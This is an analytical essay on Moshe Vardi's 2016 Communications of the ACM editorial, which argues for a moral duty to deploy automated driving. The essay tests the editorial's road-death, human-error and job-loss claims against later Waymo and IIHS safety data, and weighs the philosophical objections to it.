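# Moshe Vardi's 2016 editorial "The Moral Imperative of Artificial Intelligence"

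## What does the editorial argue?

*The Moral Imperative of Artificial Intelligence* is a one-page editorial by the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, published in the May 2016 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Vardi argues that automated driving, in which a computer drives with no human at the controls, would save so many lives that there is a moral duty to build it and put it on the roads. He also expects it to destroy millions of jobs, and argues that computing professionals also have a duty to face that harm and work on it with social scientists.

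Vardi is a logician at Rice University, known for his work on computational complexity and formal methods (mathematical techniques for checking that hardware and software behave as specified). He became editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM in 2008 and stepped down to senior editor in 2017, according to the magazine's *Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*. The editorial is an editor's letter, the opinion column at the front of an issue, which the editor-in-chief often writes. In its single page, Vardi gives no references for his figures on road deaths, doesn't name the "economists" he mentions, and settles the central moral question in one sentence, so the reader has to work out some of the reasoning.

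### From Go to driving

Vardi opens with AlphaGo's recent victory at Go. On 12 March 2016 the program, built by Google's British AI company DeepMind, won its third straight game against the champion Lee Sedol, which decided their five-game match. The computer Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the brute-force search that worked in chess had failed in Go. AlphaGo also searches a tree of possible moves, but it uses deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to cut the tree down to the branches worth examining. Vardi calls this learned sense of where to look "intuition", in quotation marks, and credits it to the numerous games AlphaGo played against itself.

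Vardi cares about the intuition because of an old argument about what machines cannot do. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and one of his examples was driving, a skill that schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace. Economists named this observation Polanyi's Paradox and treated it as a limit on automation. They reasoned that programmers cannot write instructions for a skill if nobody can state its rules, so jobs that depend on such skills would stay with people. A machine that learns from practice doesn't need anyone to state the rules, so Vardi concludes that machine learning offers a way around this limit.

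Vardi's main example is driving. He writes that economists argued in 2004 that the paradox made automating driving unlikely in the near future. He almost certainly means Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, whom MIT News describes as labor economists. In *The New Division of Labor*, Levy and Murnane (2004) set out to explain which tasks computers do better than people and what well-paid work would remain. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, trace the doubt about driving to that book's chapter "Why People Still Matter", and no other work from 2004 fits Vardi's description as well.

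Levy and Murnane chose driving as an example of pattern recognition, where no one can work out the rules. They placed such tasks at the opposite end of a scale from tasks such as arithmetic, where a computer only has to follow known rules. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee quote the key passage in a book extract published with WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012). A programmer could use a video camera and other sensors to capture what a truck driver sees, hears and feels, but a left turn against oncoming traffic depends on so many factors that Levy and Murnane found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind it.

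Levy and Murnane had worked out the theory a year earlier with David Autor, in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). The three economists call a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and "nonroutine" if people do not understand the rules well enough to put them into code. One of their examples of a nonroutine task is steering a car through city traffic. They support the definition with a quotation from Polanyi, using an ellipsis to join a phrase from page 4 of his book to a sentence from page 20. Vardi joins the same two passages in the same way, so he probably took the quotation from the economists, directly or at second hand.

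The economists were more careful than some who later quoted them. According to Frey and Osborne, Levy and Murnane asserted that driving in traffic is "insusceptible to automation", and Brynjolfsson and McAfee read them in much the same way. But Levy and Murnane were describing what was enormously difficult "at present", and they made an exception for highly structured situations. They also write in their opening chapter that the boundary between human and computer work shifts as computer scientists extend what computers can do. Autor and colleagues mention neural networks in a footnote, as a technology still in development that had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Vardi's paraphrase is fairer because it refers to the "near future".

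Vardi answers the economists with the 2005 Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A Stanford vehicle won by driving more than 100 miles along a desert trail it had not rehearsed. He doesn't mention the first Grand Challenge, held in 2004 over a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert, in which the best entrant covered less than eight miles. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Winning the Race With Ever-Smarter Machines* counts that result in favour of Levy and Murnane. Including it would have helped Vardi, because the contrast between the two years shows how fast the field was moving.

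The 2005 race falls short as a refutation, though, because a desert trail has no left turn across oncoming traffic. The economist Daniel Susskind also uses the race to show that his colleagues had underestimated machines, but he writes only that "a type of driverless car" had appeared. Google's announcement of October 2010 would have been better evidence for Vardi. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report that the company's modified Toyota Priuses had by then driven more than 1,000 miles on American roads with no human involvement, and more than 140,000 with only minor inputs from the person behind the wheel.

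After discussing the desert race, Vardi notes that technology companies and carmakers were both pursuing automated driving by 2016. He expects the technical challenges to be solved "in the coming decade", or by about 2026, but offers no further argument for the date. AlphaGo gives the forecast only loose support, because Go, unlike city driving, has a few fixed rules, and a program can lose any number of practice games without hurting anybody.

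### Lives and jobs

The moral argument begins with a standard for judging technology. In 1843 Ada Lovelace, known for her writing on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, told Babbage that she wanted computing to serve "the most effective use of mankind". Vardi finds it hard to think of any computing technology, other than automated driving, that people could deploy within "a decade or two" and that would do humanity as much good. The imperative in the title therefore covers only one application of artificial intelligence.

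Vardi writes that car accidents kill about 1.25 million people worldwide every year and that human error causes over 90% of the accidents, so automation could save more than a million lives a year and prevent countless injuries. The estimate of lives saved is roughly the product of the first two figures. It assumes that automated vehicles replace human drivers everywhere and avoid human errors without adding many of their own.

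Vardi weighs this against the harm to workers. By his count, close to 10% of US jobs involve operating a vehicle, and he expects most of them to disappear. As a precedent, he cites American manufacturing, where output in constant dollars was at a record high while employment, which peaked around 1980, had fallen below its 1947 level. He suggests that the loss of millions of jobs to automation "may explain" the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton's finding that mortality among white middle-aged Americans had risen over 25 years through suicide and the effects of substance abuse. This implies that job losses may also lead to deaths, although Vardi does not count those deaths as a harm of job loss when he compares the two sides.

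Vardi argues that saving lives and preventing injuries "must take precedence", and so "we have a moral imperative to develop and deploy automated driving". The labour problem, he says, needs a "sociopolitical" solution, not a technical one. He closes by arguing that computing professionals have a second imperative to acknowledge the adverse social consequences of the technology they develop and to work with social scientists to find ways to address them.

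### Two duties from one set of facts

Laid out in steps, with the unstated ones marked, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Human error causes most deaths on the road.
2. Automated driving would prevent most of those deaths. (Vardi infers this from step 1. He does not discuss errors that the machines might make.)
3. Engineers can solve the remaining technical problems within about a decade.
4. Automated driving would also eliminate most driving jobs, at great human cost.
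5. Saving lives and preventing injuries takes precedence over that cost.
6. Therefore we must develop and deploy automated driving. This is the duty to deploy.
7. Technology alone cannot solve the labour problem. It needs social and political measures.
8. People who develop a technology bear some responsibility for its effects on society. (Unstated.)
9. Therefore computing professionals must acknowledge the harm and work with social scientists on it. This is the duty to address consequences.

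The duty to deploy rests on steps 1 to 5, and the duty to address consequences rests on steps 4, 7 and 8. They share only step 4, the loss of jobs. This loss is a harm that the benefits of deployment must outweigh, so the case for deployment would be stronger if the jobs survived. The duty to address consequences, however, would not arise without it. A reader who rejects the ranking in step 5 can reject the duty to deploy and still accept the duty to address consequences, while someone who thinks engineers are responsible only for whether their machines work can accept just the duty to deploy.

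The duties also differ in scope and strictness. The first concerns a single technology and requires that vehicles be put on the road. The second covers any technology that computing professionals develop, but requires only acknowledgement and engagement. It does not require that displaced drivers receive anything, and Vardi does not make the duty to deploy depend on social scientists finding an answer for them.

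Vardi is less clear about who owes the first duty. He assigns the second to "computing professionals" but the first only to "we", which in a magazine for ACM members presumably means the same people. They can develop automated driving, but deploying it also depends on carmakers, legislators and buyers, and Vardi does not say what each group should do.

### The same case in February 2016

Vardi had made most of the editorial's moral argument a month before the AlphaGo match, around the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in Washington, and none of the argument depends on AlphaGo. The meeting's programme for 14 February included the session *Emergence of Intelligent Machines* (AAAS, 2016). Selman, Vardi and Wallach (2016) took questions from the public online that day and listed Vardi's talk as "Smart Robots and Their Impact on Employment".

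Jobs were the first concern in Washington. *Intelligent robots threaten millions of jobs* (Santini, 2016) quotes Vardi asking what humans will do if machines can do almost any human work. *AI experts say robots could spark unemployment* (Cosmic Log, 2016) reports his complaint that the issue was "nowhere on the radar screen" in a presidential election year. Fortune (2016) reports that he called for a new idea of the good life "without work", and cites self-driving cars as the scientists' prime example of robots replacing workers.

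Vardi makes the case for deployment in an interview from the following week, The Huffington Post's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Millions Of Lives*. He gives the same number of road deaths and the same share of American jobs as in the editorial, with a slightly higher figure for human error, 95%. He grants that automation will eliminate millions of jobs, but says that deploying it is "a moral imperative" because it would save so many lives. The editorial later weighs lives against jobs in the same way. Asked in the interview what the displacement of drivers would mean for the economy, Vardi talks about rethinking the economic system and perhaps guaranteeing everyone a basic income, but he doesn't mention any special duty for computing professionals. He added that duty, the second imperative, when he wrote the editorial for his own profession.

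In the February interview, Vardi expected driving to be automated within 25 years, much longer than the decade he forecasts in the editorial. The two forecasts are compatible because the editorial's decade covers only the engineering, and the obstacles he listed in the interview were mostly not technical. Human drivers misjudge driverless cars and run into them, state laws require a driver, and nobody had settled who would be liable. Vardi mentions none of these obstacles in the editorial. He also warned the interviewer that people always underestimate how long new technologies take to develop.

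## Have its facts and forecasts held up?

### Where people die on the road

Vardi's figure for road deaths is still roughly right. His 2016 editorial in *Communications of the ACM* gave 1.25 million a year, and the World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) gives 1.16 million for 2025. The 21% is the drop in the death rate since 2011. Because the world's population grew over those years, the number of deaths fell by only 9%, according to *WHO new data*, by the road-safety charity iRAP.

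Automated driving would have to reach poorer countries to save Vardi's million lives. According to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026), 92% of road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, which have about 60% of the world's vehicles. The other 8% comes to roughly 93,000 deaths a year, so ending every road death in rich countries alone would save less than a tenth of Vardi's million. Some Chinese cities have driverless taxis, but most poorer countries have none, and they have also benefited least from ordinary road safety improvements. AP's *Road deaths declined globally since 1990 except in poorer countries* (2026) describes a Lancet Public Health study which found that death rates fell by more than 30% worldwide between 1990 and 2023, with little of the improvement in lower-income countries.

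More than half of the people killed on the road are pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. Motorcyclists alone make up nearly a third, and the number of motorcycles more than tripled between 2011 and 2025, according to WHO. An automated car might avoid hitting a motorcyclist, but it would not stop one from skidding off the road. Ten countries halved their road deaths in the decade to 2021, when there were hardly any driverless cars.

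### What "human error" means

Vardi gives no source for his claim that human error causes over 90% of accidents. The most likely source is *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015), a statistical note from the US road-safety agency, NHTSA. Between 2005 and 2007, the agency's investigators examined 5,470 crashes at the scene, a weighted sample representing about 2.2 million crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. They normally picked one "critical reason" for each crash. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the surroundings in 2%, and could not determine it in the rest.

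A critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash, and often "the last failure in the causal chain". NHTSA warns that it is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. Suppose a driver takes an icy, unlit bend with no barrier too fast and hits a tree. If investigators choose speed as the critical reason, the crash counts toward the 94%. That figure doesn't reflect the ice, the darkness or the lack of a barrier, although fixing any of them might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

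The 94% is therefore not the share of crashes a computer would prevent. About 41% of the drivers' critical reasons were failures of recognition, such as distraction or not looking. A computer doesn't get bored, but it can fail to recognise things for other reasons. Another 33% were bad decisions, such as speeding or misjudging a gap, and a computer avoids those only if its designers make it drive cautiously and it predicts other people well.

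The 94% isn't an upper limit either, because a good driver can sometimes avoid a crash that somebody else starts. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo was simulating its own product, so the results are weak evidence for the exact numbers.

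Vardi also applies the statistic to deaths worldwide, though it comes from a survey of American crashes, most of which killed nobody.

### The arithmetic of a million lives

A simple formula shows how much the editorial's estimate depends on its assumptions:

lives saved = deaths × share of driving automated × reduction in deaths per mile

Vardi's calculation is 1.25 million × 1 × 0.9, or 1.125 million lives saved. This holds only if computers drive every mile in the world, including those travelled by motorcycle, and cause no additional deaths. But a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018.

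If computers drove 20% of the miles and deaths on those miles fell by 80%, 200,000 lives would be saved each year (1.25 million × 0.2 × 0.8). These inputs are only illustrative. The result is less than a fifth of Vardi's total, and it assumes that the automated miles were originally as deadly as all the others. If the same percentages applied only in high-income countries, about 15,000 lives would be saved each year, based on the 2025 death count.

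### How safe are driverless cars?

In 2016 any figure for the reduction was a guess. There is now data, mostly from Waymo, because it publishes how far its cars drive and its American competitors publish little or nothing.

The most useful outside study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The study compared about 50 million miles that Waymo cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It excluded freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use.

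Deciding which crashes to count was hard because companies had to report almost any contact to the federal government, while people often don't report real damage. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

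Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgement about the police is subjective. IIHS paid for the study, but the mileage data came from Waymo, and two of the three authors had earlier worked with Waymo staff to write a checklist for such research.

A year earlier, Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, had published *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, they found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes than for human drivers. Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, and added Atlanta. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death.

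The institute and the company agree closely on injuries, but the rates behind their percentages are far apart.

| Crashes with injuries, per million miles | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, all cities | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Waymo, all cities | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Teoh and colleagues, San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
| Waymo, San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

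Waymo's comparison uses a human injury-crash rate two and a half times as high as the institute's, and five times as high in San Francisco. This is partly because Waymo raises its rate to account for unreported injury crashes. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's weighting is defensible, since a downtown taxi faces more hazards than a suburban commuter. But the size of the benefit in any one city depends heavily on which human drivers the researchers choose for comparison. When the institute counted all reportable crashes in San Francisco, with or without injuries, Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower than that of human drivers.

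Both comparisons use actual human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. That is the right baseline for Vardi's claim, which is about deaths that happen now. But the comparisons don't show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person.

The injury figures are harder to compare because robotaxis drive many miles with nobody inside. About half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used federal reports from all operators to estimate the effect. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured somebody, against 66% of those involving human drivers. For driverless cars with passengers the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments are also down by 82%.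 This is a good answer and suggests that most of the benefit is real.

Jang also reports a result relevant to the old argument about Polanyi's Paradox. Levy and Murnane had used the left turn against oncoming traffic as their example of something too hard to program. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a smaller share of all crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, between 23% and 46% as large. Jang used a language model to sort the crashes and could not directly check its accuracy for this type, and a smaller share does not by itself show a lower crash rate. Still, Waymo's 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections also suggests that driverless cars have fewer of these crashes.

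### Can the record speak about deaths?

So far, there is at best weak evidence that driverless cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or about one for every 45 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as those drivers would have a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash. To rule out that kind of luck with 95% confidence, a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without one.

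Waymo has now driven twice that far, but it groups deaths with serious injuries and doesn't publish a separate figure for them. It says its mileage is still too small for a statistical test of deaths alone. Its percentages imply about three crashes involving death or serious injury where human drivers would have had 58, so there cannot have been many deaths, unless they are among the cases for which Waymo has no police report.

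The safety researcher Philip Koopman made the same objection in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, when Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. He called the company's message that it was already saving lives disingenuous, and estimated that it would need perhaps 20 years without a fatality to show that it was no worse than an average American driver. Waymo now gives ten times as many rides, which would cut the 20 years to about two. Single events will still matter a great deal, and Waymo's statistics include crashes regardless of who is at fault. In August 2026, for example, a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

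The number of lives saved so far is tiny. Waymo's 271 million miles are about what Americans drive in 45 minutes. At the rate for human drivers in the institute's data, that distance would produce about six fatal crashes, so Waymo cannot have prevented many more than six.

Teoh and colleagues point out that more driving could also reduce the benefit. Waymo answers that total mileage would have to grow by over 80% before crashes rose, but this is the wrong calculation. If its cars crash a fifth as often per mile as human drivers, crashes rise only when the fleet drives more than five miles for each mile of human driving it replaces. A robotaxi ride that replaces a train journey replaces no human driving, so it adds a little risk.

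### The ten-year forecast

Vardi expected engineers to solve the technical challenges by about May 2026. By then, Waymo's driverless cars were carrying paying passengers in several large cities, which many people in 2016 would have accepted as a solution. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 15 American metropolitan areas in October. *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (MATR, 2026) reports more than 500,000 rides a week.

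Waymo's robotaxi service is growing quickly. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October, the company was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the present fleet at roughly 4,000. So far, Waymo only has plans for Canada, Japan and several European countries.

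These cars still work only within limits. Engineers class them as Level 4, meaning they need no human supervision under certain conditions, such as a mapped area or suitable weather. Level 5, a car that can drive anywhere a person can, does not exist, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's cars can request help from a remote human when they encounter a confusing situation. The company's safety figures cover surface streets in places with little snow, so Denver's winter will provide evidence on how the cars handle snow. One company's success also doesn't guarantee that others will succeed. Cruise, once a rival in San Francisco, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

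Vardi was roughly right about the technology in favourable places, but wrong if he meant driving in general. In February 2016 he estimated that driving would be automated within 25 years, a period that ends in 2041.

Most drivers who have any automation today have a different kind from Waymo's, which steers and brakes but needs a person to watch it, so Waymo's safety record is not evidence that these systems are safe. In the same issue as Vardi's editorial, Stephen Casner, Edwin Hutchins and Don Norman argued that people are poor at supervising a machine that seldom needs them, and slow to take over when it does. Ten years later, IIHS makes the same complaint about systems such as Ford's BlueCruise, saying that supervision is monotonous, attention drifts, and many drivers trust the car too much.

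### Jobs, factories and mortality

Vardi's figure of "close to 10%" of American jobs is about right if it includes everyone who drives at work. Economists at the US Department of Commerce later counted 15.5 million such workers in 2015, or one in nine. But only 3.8 million of them were drivers by occupation. The rest, such as plumbers, drove to do other work, which a self-driving van wouldn't replace. Even if every professional driver lost their job, that would be a quarter of the total, so Vardi's forecast that the majority of these jobs will disappear doesn't follow from his figure.

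Driverless taxis cannot have eliminated many jobs yet either. If each of Waymo's 4,000 cars had replaced three full-time drivers, which is a generous assumption, the loss would be 12,000 jobs.

Vardi's manufacturing precedent is accurate about employment, which peaked in 1979 and was lower in 2016 than in 1947. It is weaker on the cause, because trade contributed to the decline as well as automation. David Autor, who helped develop the theory of routine tasks, estimated with colleagues that competition from Chinese imports eliminated at least two million U.S. jobs between 1999 and 2011, in manufacturing and other sectors.

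The editorial overstates how long mortality had been rising. Case and Deaton found that the death rate among white Americans aged 45 to 54 rose from 1999 to 2013, after falling for two decades, so the increase had lasted about 15 years rather than the 25 Vardi gives. He correctly names suicide and substance abuse as the causes, but manufacturing jobs had been disappearing since 1979, long before the death rate began to rise. The spread of prescription opioids in the late 1990s fits the timing better, although losing work may have made people more vulnerable to them. Vardi wrote only that automation "may explain" the deaths, and the study did not test whether it did.

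## How did readers respond, and does the moral argument hold?

### The letters pages

Almost nobody answered the editorial in print. Its page on the *Communications of the ACM* website has no comments, although older ones may have been lost. dblp's index, *Communications of the ACM, Volume 59*, lists the headline of each month's opening letter. From June to December 2016, those letters covered phone encryption, computational thinking, computer security, election auditing, academic rankings and the semantic web, and the index lists no letters page for October. The August page, *Future Cyberdefenses Will Defeat Cyberattacks on PCs*, also has letters on software tuning and programming interfaces, but none on driving. Because the index lists only opening letters, it could miss a short letter further down the page in another month.

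Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars*, published in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, quote Vardi as saying that automated driving could save about a million lives a year. The wording differs from the editorial's, so they may have taken it from an interview. They list the estimate among the cars' "touted benefits" and don't dispute it, then ask what the designers owe the public. On the last page, they complain that "economic forces and technological momentum have superseded the public good", because cars with significant automation were already on public roads.

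Readers argued with Vardi on other subjects. When he attacked academic rankings in September 2016, two professors wrote in, and Communications of the ACM (2016) printed his reply to one of them. His columns on weapons and on women in computing also drew letters, and both exchanges are relevant to the driving editorial.

### Weapons and politics

*On Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which Vardi published in December 2015, introduced a debate about banning weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Stephen Goose wanted a ban because he thought leaving life-and-death decisions to machines crosses a moral line. Ronald Arkin replied that well-designed machines could spare civilians. Vardi sided with neither. He thought the idea of autonomy was too vague to support a ban, and he doubted that military designers would put civilians first, since they work mainly on making weapons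 more lethal.

In March 2016 the magazine published a reply from Bjarte Østvold, a reader in Oslo. Østvold thought the ACM Code of Ethics already offered a way to resolve Vardi's difficulty. Its first two "moral imperatives" are to contribute to society and human well-being and to avoid harm to others, and he urged ACM members to consider whether they should work on weapons at all. He also objected that Arkin assumed benevolent users, and that Arkin's reasons equally supported a simpler measure, automatic safeguards on human-controlled weapons.

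The code settles less than Østvold hoped. Another reader complained to Communications of the ACM in 2017 that the code doesn't cover the responsibilities of members who build weapons. Its imperatives are also so general that an engineer could cite the one about well-being to support driverless cars and the one about harm to oppose putting truck drivers out of work.

Arkin argues for robot weapons as Vardi argues for robot cars, claiming that machines will make fewer deadly mistakes than people and that morality therefore requires us to use them. In December Vardi resisted that inference by asking what the designers would really be trying to achieve, but in May he didn't ask this about carmakers. The cases differ because a carmaker that kills its customers will lose business, though it also has a reason to sell early. Automatic emergency braking, in cars that people still drive, is a counterpart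 to Østvold's simpler measure.

The 2018 exchange was about what belongs in the magazine. Vardi had written that women were being pushed out of computing. In *Teach the Law (and the AI) ‘Foreseeability’*, a page of readers' letters in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich objected that "pushed out" implied intention, but the hiring committees he had served on tried hard to recruit women. He compared the column's political correctness to what he had seen at a Soviet university, and he sympathised with Bob Toxen, an earlier letter writer who wanted the ACM and its magazine to stay out of politics. Vardi replied that his claim was about action and that he had given evidence for it. Andrew Chien, then editor-in-chief, answered that computing matters too much to society for the magazine to take a narrow view.

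None of them mentioned the driving editorial. But anyone who agrees with Toxen has a reason to reject Vardi's claim that there is a duty to address consequences, because Vardi says the labour problem needs a "sociopolitical" solution.

### Does a large benefit create a duty, and for whom?

The philosopher Don Howard had already made a stronger case for the duty to deploy driverless cars in *Robots on the Road*, which seems to date from 2013 and so is not a reply to Vardi. Like Vardi, Howard expects the cars to save more than a million lives a year. He adds that they would give blind and disabled people independent mobility, and would revive city centres because shared cars that drive away by themselves need no parking there. He calls any delay by designers, manufacturers, regulators or consumers a moral failing, and says those responsible have blood on their hands.

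Howard also claims that the change would have "only the most minimal economic cost" and no other serious drawback, but he doesn't mention people who drive for a living. Vardi's argument is more careful because he considers the lost jobs and still concludes that the same duty exists. Neither writer explains why a benefit of this size creates an obligation.

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer offered a principle that could fill the gap: if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. His example is a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and must wade in, even if it muddies his clothes. The principle fits automated driving awkwardly, because the engineers who automate driving give up very little themselves and truck drivers bear the loss. The passer-by can also save the child alone, whereas no programmer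 can automate driving alone, and a database specialist does nothing wrong by staying with databases.

The best reply is that the duty belongs to society and that people have different shares of it. Companies should build the cars and report honestly on how they perform, regulators should license them once they are safe enough, and engineers who choose to work on them should do it well. Borenstein and colleagues use a set of rules for computing professionals that divides responsibility in a similar way. Under these rules, everyone who designs, develops or deploys a system shares moral responsibility for it and for its foreseeable effects, but the rules don't oblige anyone to take part.

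A duty on society also raises the question of who may decide for it. *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (Himmelreich, 2020), published in the same magazine, discusses this question without citing Vardi. Its example is a self-driving car turning left against oncoming traffic. Each turn carries a tiny risk, but across a large fleet the risks add up to a significant number of injuries. Designers could reduce that number by sending cars around the block, but passengers would lose time. Himmelreich argues that neither a moral theory nor a survey should settle this trade-off. People disagree about it for good reasons, and a private company may lack the authority to choose for everyone, so he suggests regulation or public participation.

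The same reasoning applies to deployment as a whole. Computing professionals can tell the public that automated driving would save lives, but the size of the benefit doesn't give them the authority to impose it. Vardi's "we" therefore describes citizens and their governments better than it describes ACM members.

### Cheaper ways to save the same lives

Even a government that accepts a duty to prevent road deaths doesn't have to start with automation, because crash barriers, lower speed limits, motorcycle helmets and better buses also save lives. Vardi compares automated driving only with other computing technologies, so he never claims it is the best way to make roads safer. In Scientific American's *Readers Respond to the June 2016 Issue* (2016), a reader makes a similar point about forecasts of automated trucks and buses travelling in convoy, noting that trains already do this.

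Suppose that ordinary measures, such as road barriers, halved road deaths from Vardi's 1.25 million to 625,000 a year. Automation that prevented 90% of the remaining deaths would save about 560,000 lives a year instead of 1.125 million. That is still an enormous benefit, but just as many drivers would lose their jobs, so automation would save half as many lives per job lost. If a barrier can prevent a death, nobody has to lose their job to prevent it. Vardi's ranking of lives above jobs therefore applies only to the deaths that automation would prevent and other feasible measures wouldn't.

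A defender of the duty can answer that these measures rarely compete with self-driving cars for the same resources. Investors in robotaxis would not otherwise pay for footpaths in poor countries, and software engineers are not trained to build them. Voters also resist low speed limits, which save nobody if no government adopts them. This answer is good where private money pays for the cars, but weaker where public money does. Borenstein and colleagues report that the Obama administration planned to request $4 billion over ten years for self-driving research and infrastructure, money that could have paid for many barriers instead.

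### How safe is safe enough?

Vardi doesn't say how much safer than a human driver a car must be before its makers release it. A German government commission on the ethics of automated driving proposed a minimum in 2017. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, quote its rule that licensing is unjustifiable unless the system "promises to produce at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission was not answering Vardi, and its rule is much weaker than his imperative, because it doesn't require governments to license cars that meet the minimum. The commission also called a legal obligation to use the technology ethically questionable if it meant submitting to technological imperatives.

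The word "promises" is important because nobody can prove a small reduction in deaths before release. Human drivers have about one fatal crash for every 45 million miles, so a fleet that was 10% safer would have to drive roughly 12 billion miles before the improvement could be distinguished from chance. That is more than 40 times what Waymo has driven. A regulator has to rely on data from less serious crashes, simulation and engineering evidence, or wait a very long time.

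Delaying automated cars can also lead to deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, compares releasing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. It does not address Vardi either. Kalra and Groves modelled hundreds of scenarios, varying how quickly the cars improved, how quickly they spread and how much people drove. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of them, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

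A simplified example shows where such a difference comes from. In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and drive a tenth of the miles would save 400 lives a year (40,000 × 0.1 × 0.1), or 2,000 over five years. Later, cars that are 90% safer and drive half the miles would save 18,000 a year. This mature system would save as many lives in about 40 days as early release did in five years. Early release therefore matters mainly because it could change when the mature system arrives. It could bring that date forward, because companies learn from real traffic, or push it back, because early crashes turn the public against the cars.

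Cruise's withdrawal from San Francisco suggests that a setback could plausibly last more than 40 days. But Waymo has improved and expanded by driving on public roads, which it could hardly have done in simulation alone. The RAND result is a good reason not to demand near-perfection, but a poor one for releasing a car that is barely better than a person, especially if the company has been careless.

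Several writers at the time wanted more caution. Koopman and Michael Wagner argued in a Pittsburgh newspaper that a lot of testing remained before wide deployment (Koopman 2016, *Op-Ed About Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Borenstein and colleagues wanted stricter standards for self-driving cars than for ordinary ones, noting that the Ford Pinto of the 1970s, notorious for its dangerous rear fuel tank, had met the safety standards of its day. In a 2018 letter in Communications of the ACM, Evelyn McDonald, a reader in Florida, worried that market share and profit drive product releases more than any study of possible outcomes does. If she is right, the companies with the best evidence about a car's safety also have the most to gain from releasing it early.

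### Does a single death still matter?

In May 2016, the month of the editorial, a driver died when his Tesla, running on the partial automation system Autopilot, went under a trailer crossing the road. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told a reporter to "do the bloody math", claiming that Autopilot would have saved about half a million lives a year if everyone had it. In *Tesla Autopilot Crash*, the philosopher Lin replies to Musk, not Vardi, but his objection applies to any argument based on the total number of lives saved. Lin accepts that numbers matter, but points out that automated cars will crash in different ways from cars driven by people, and so may kill different people. He thinks a person watching the road would have seen the truck and braked or swerved.

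Suppose automation cuts a city's total road deaths from 100 to 60 a year, while deaths among cyclists rise from 10 to 20. Although fewer people would die overall, cyclists could reasonably object to facing twice the risk so that people in cars can be safer.

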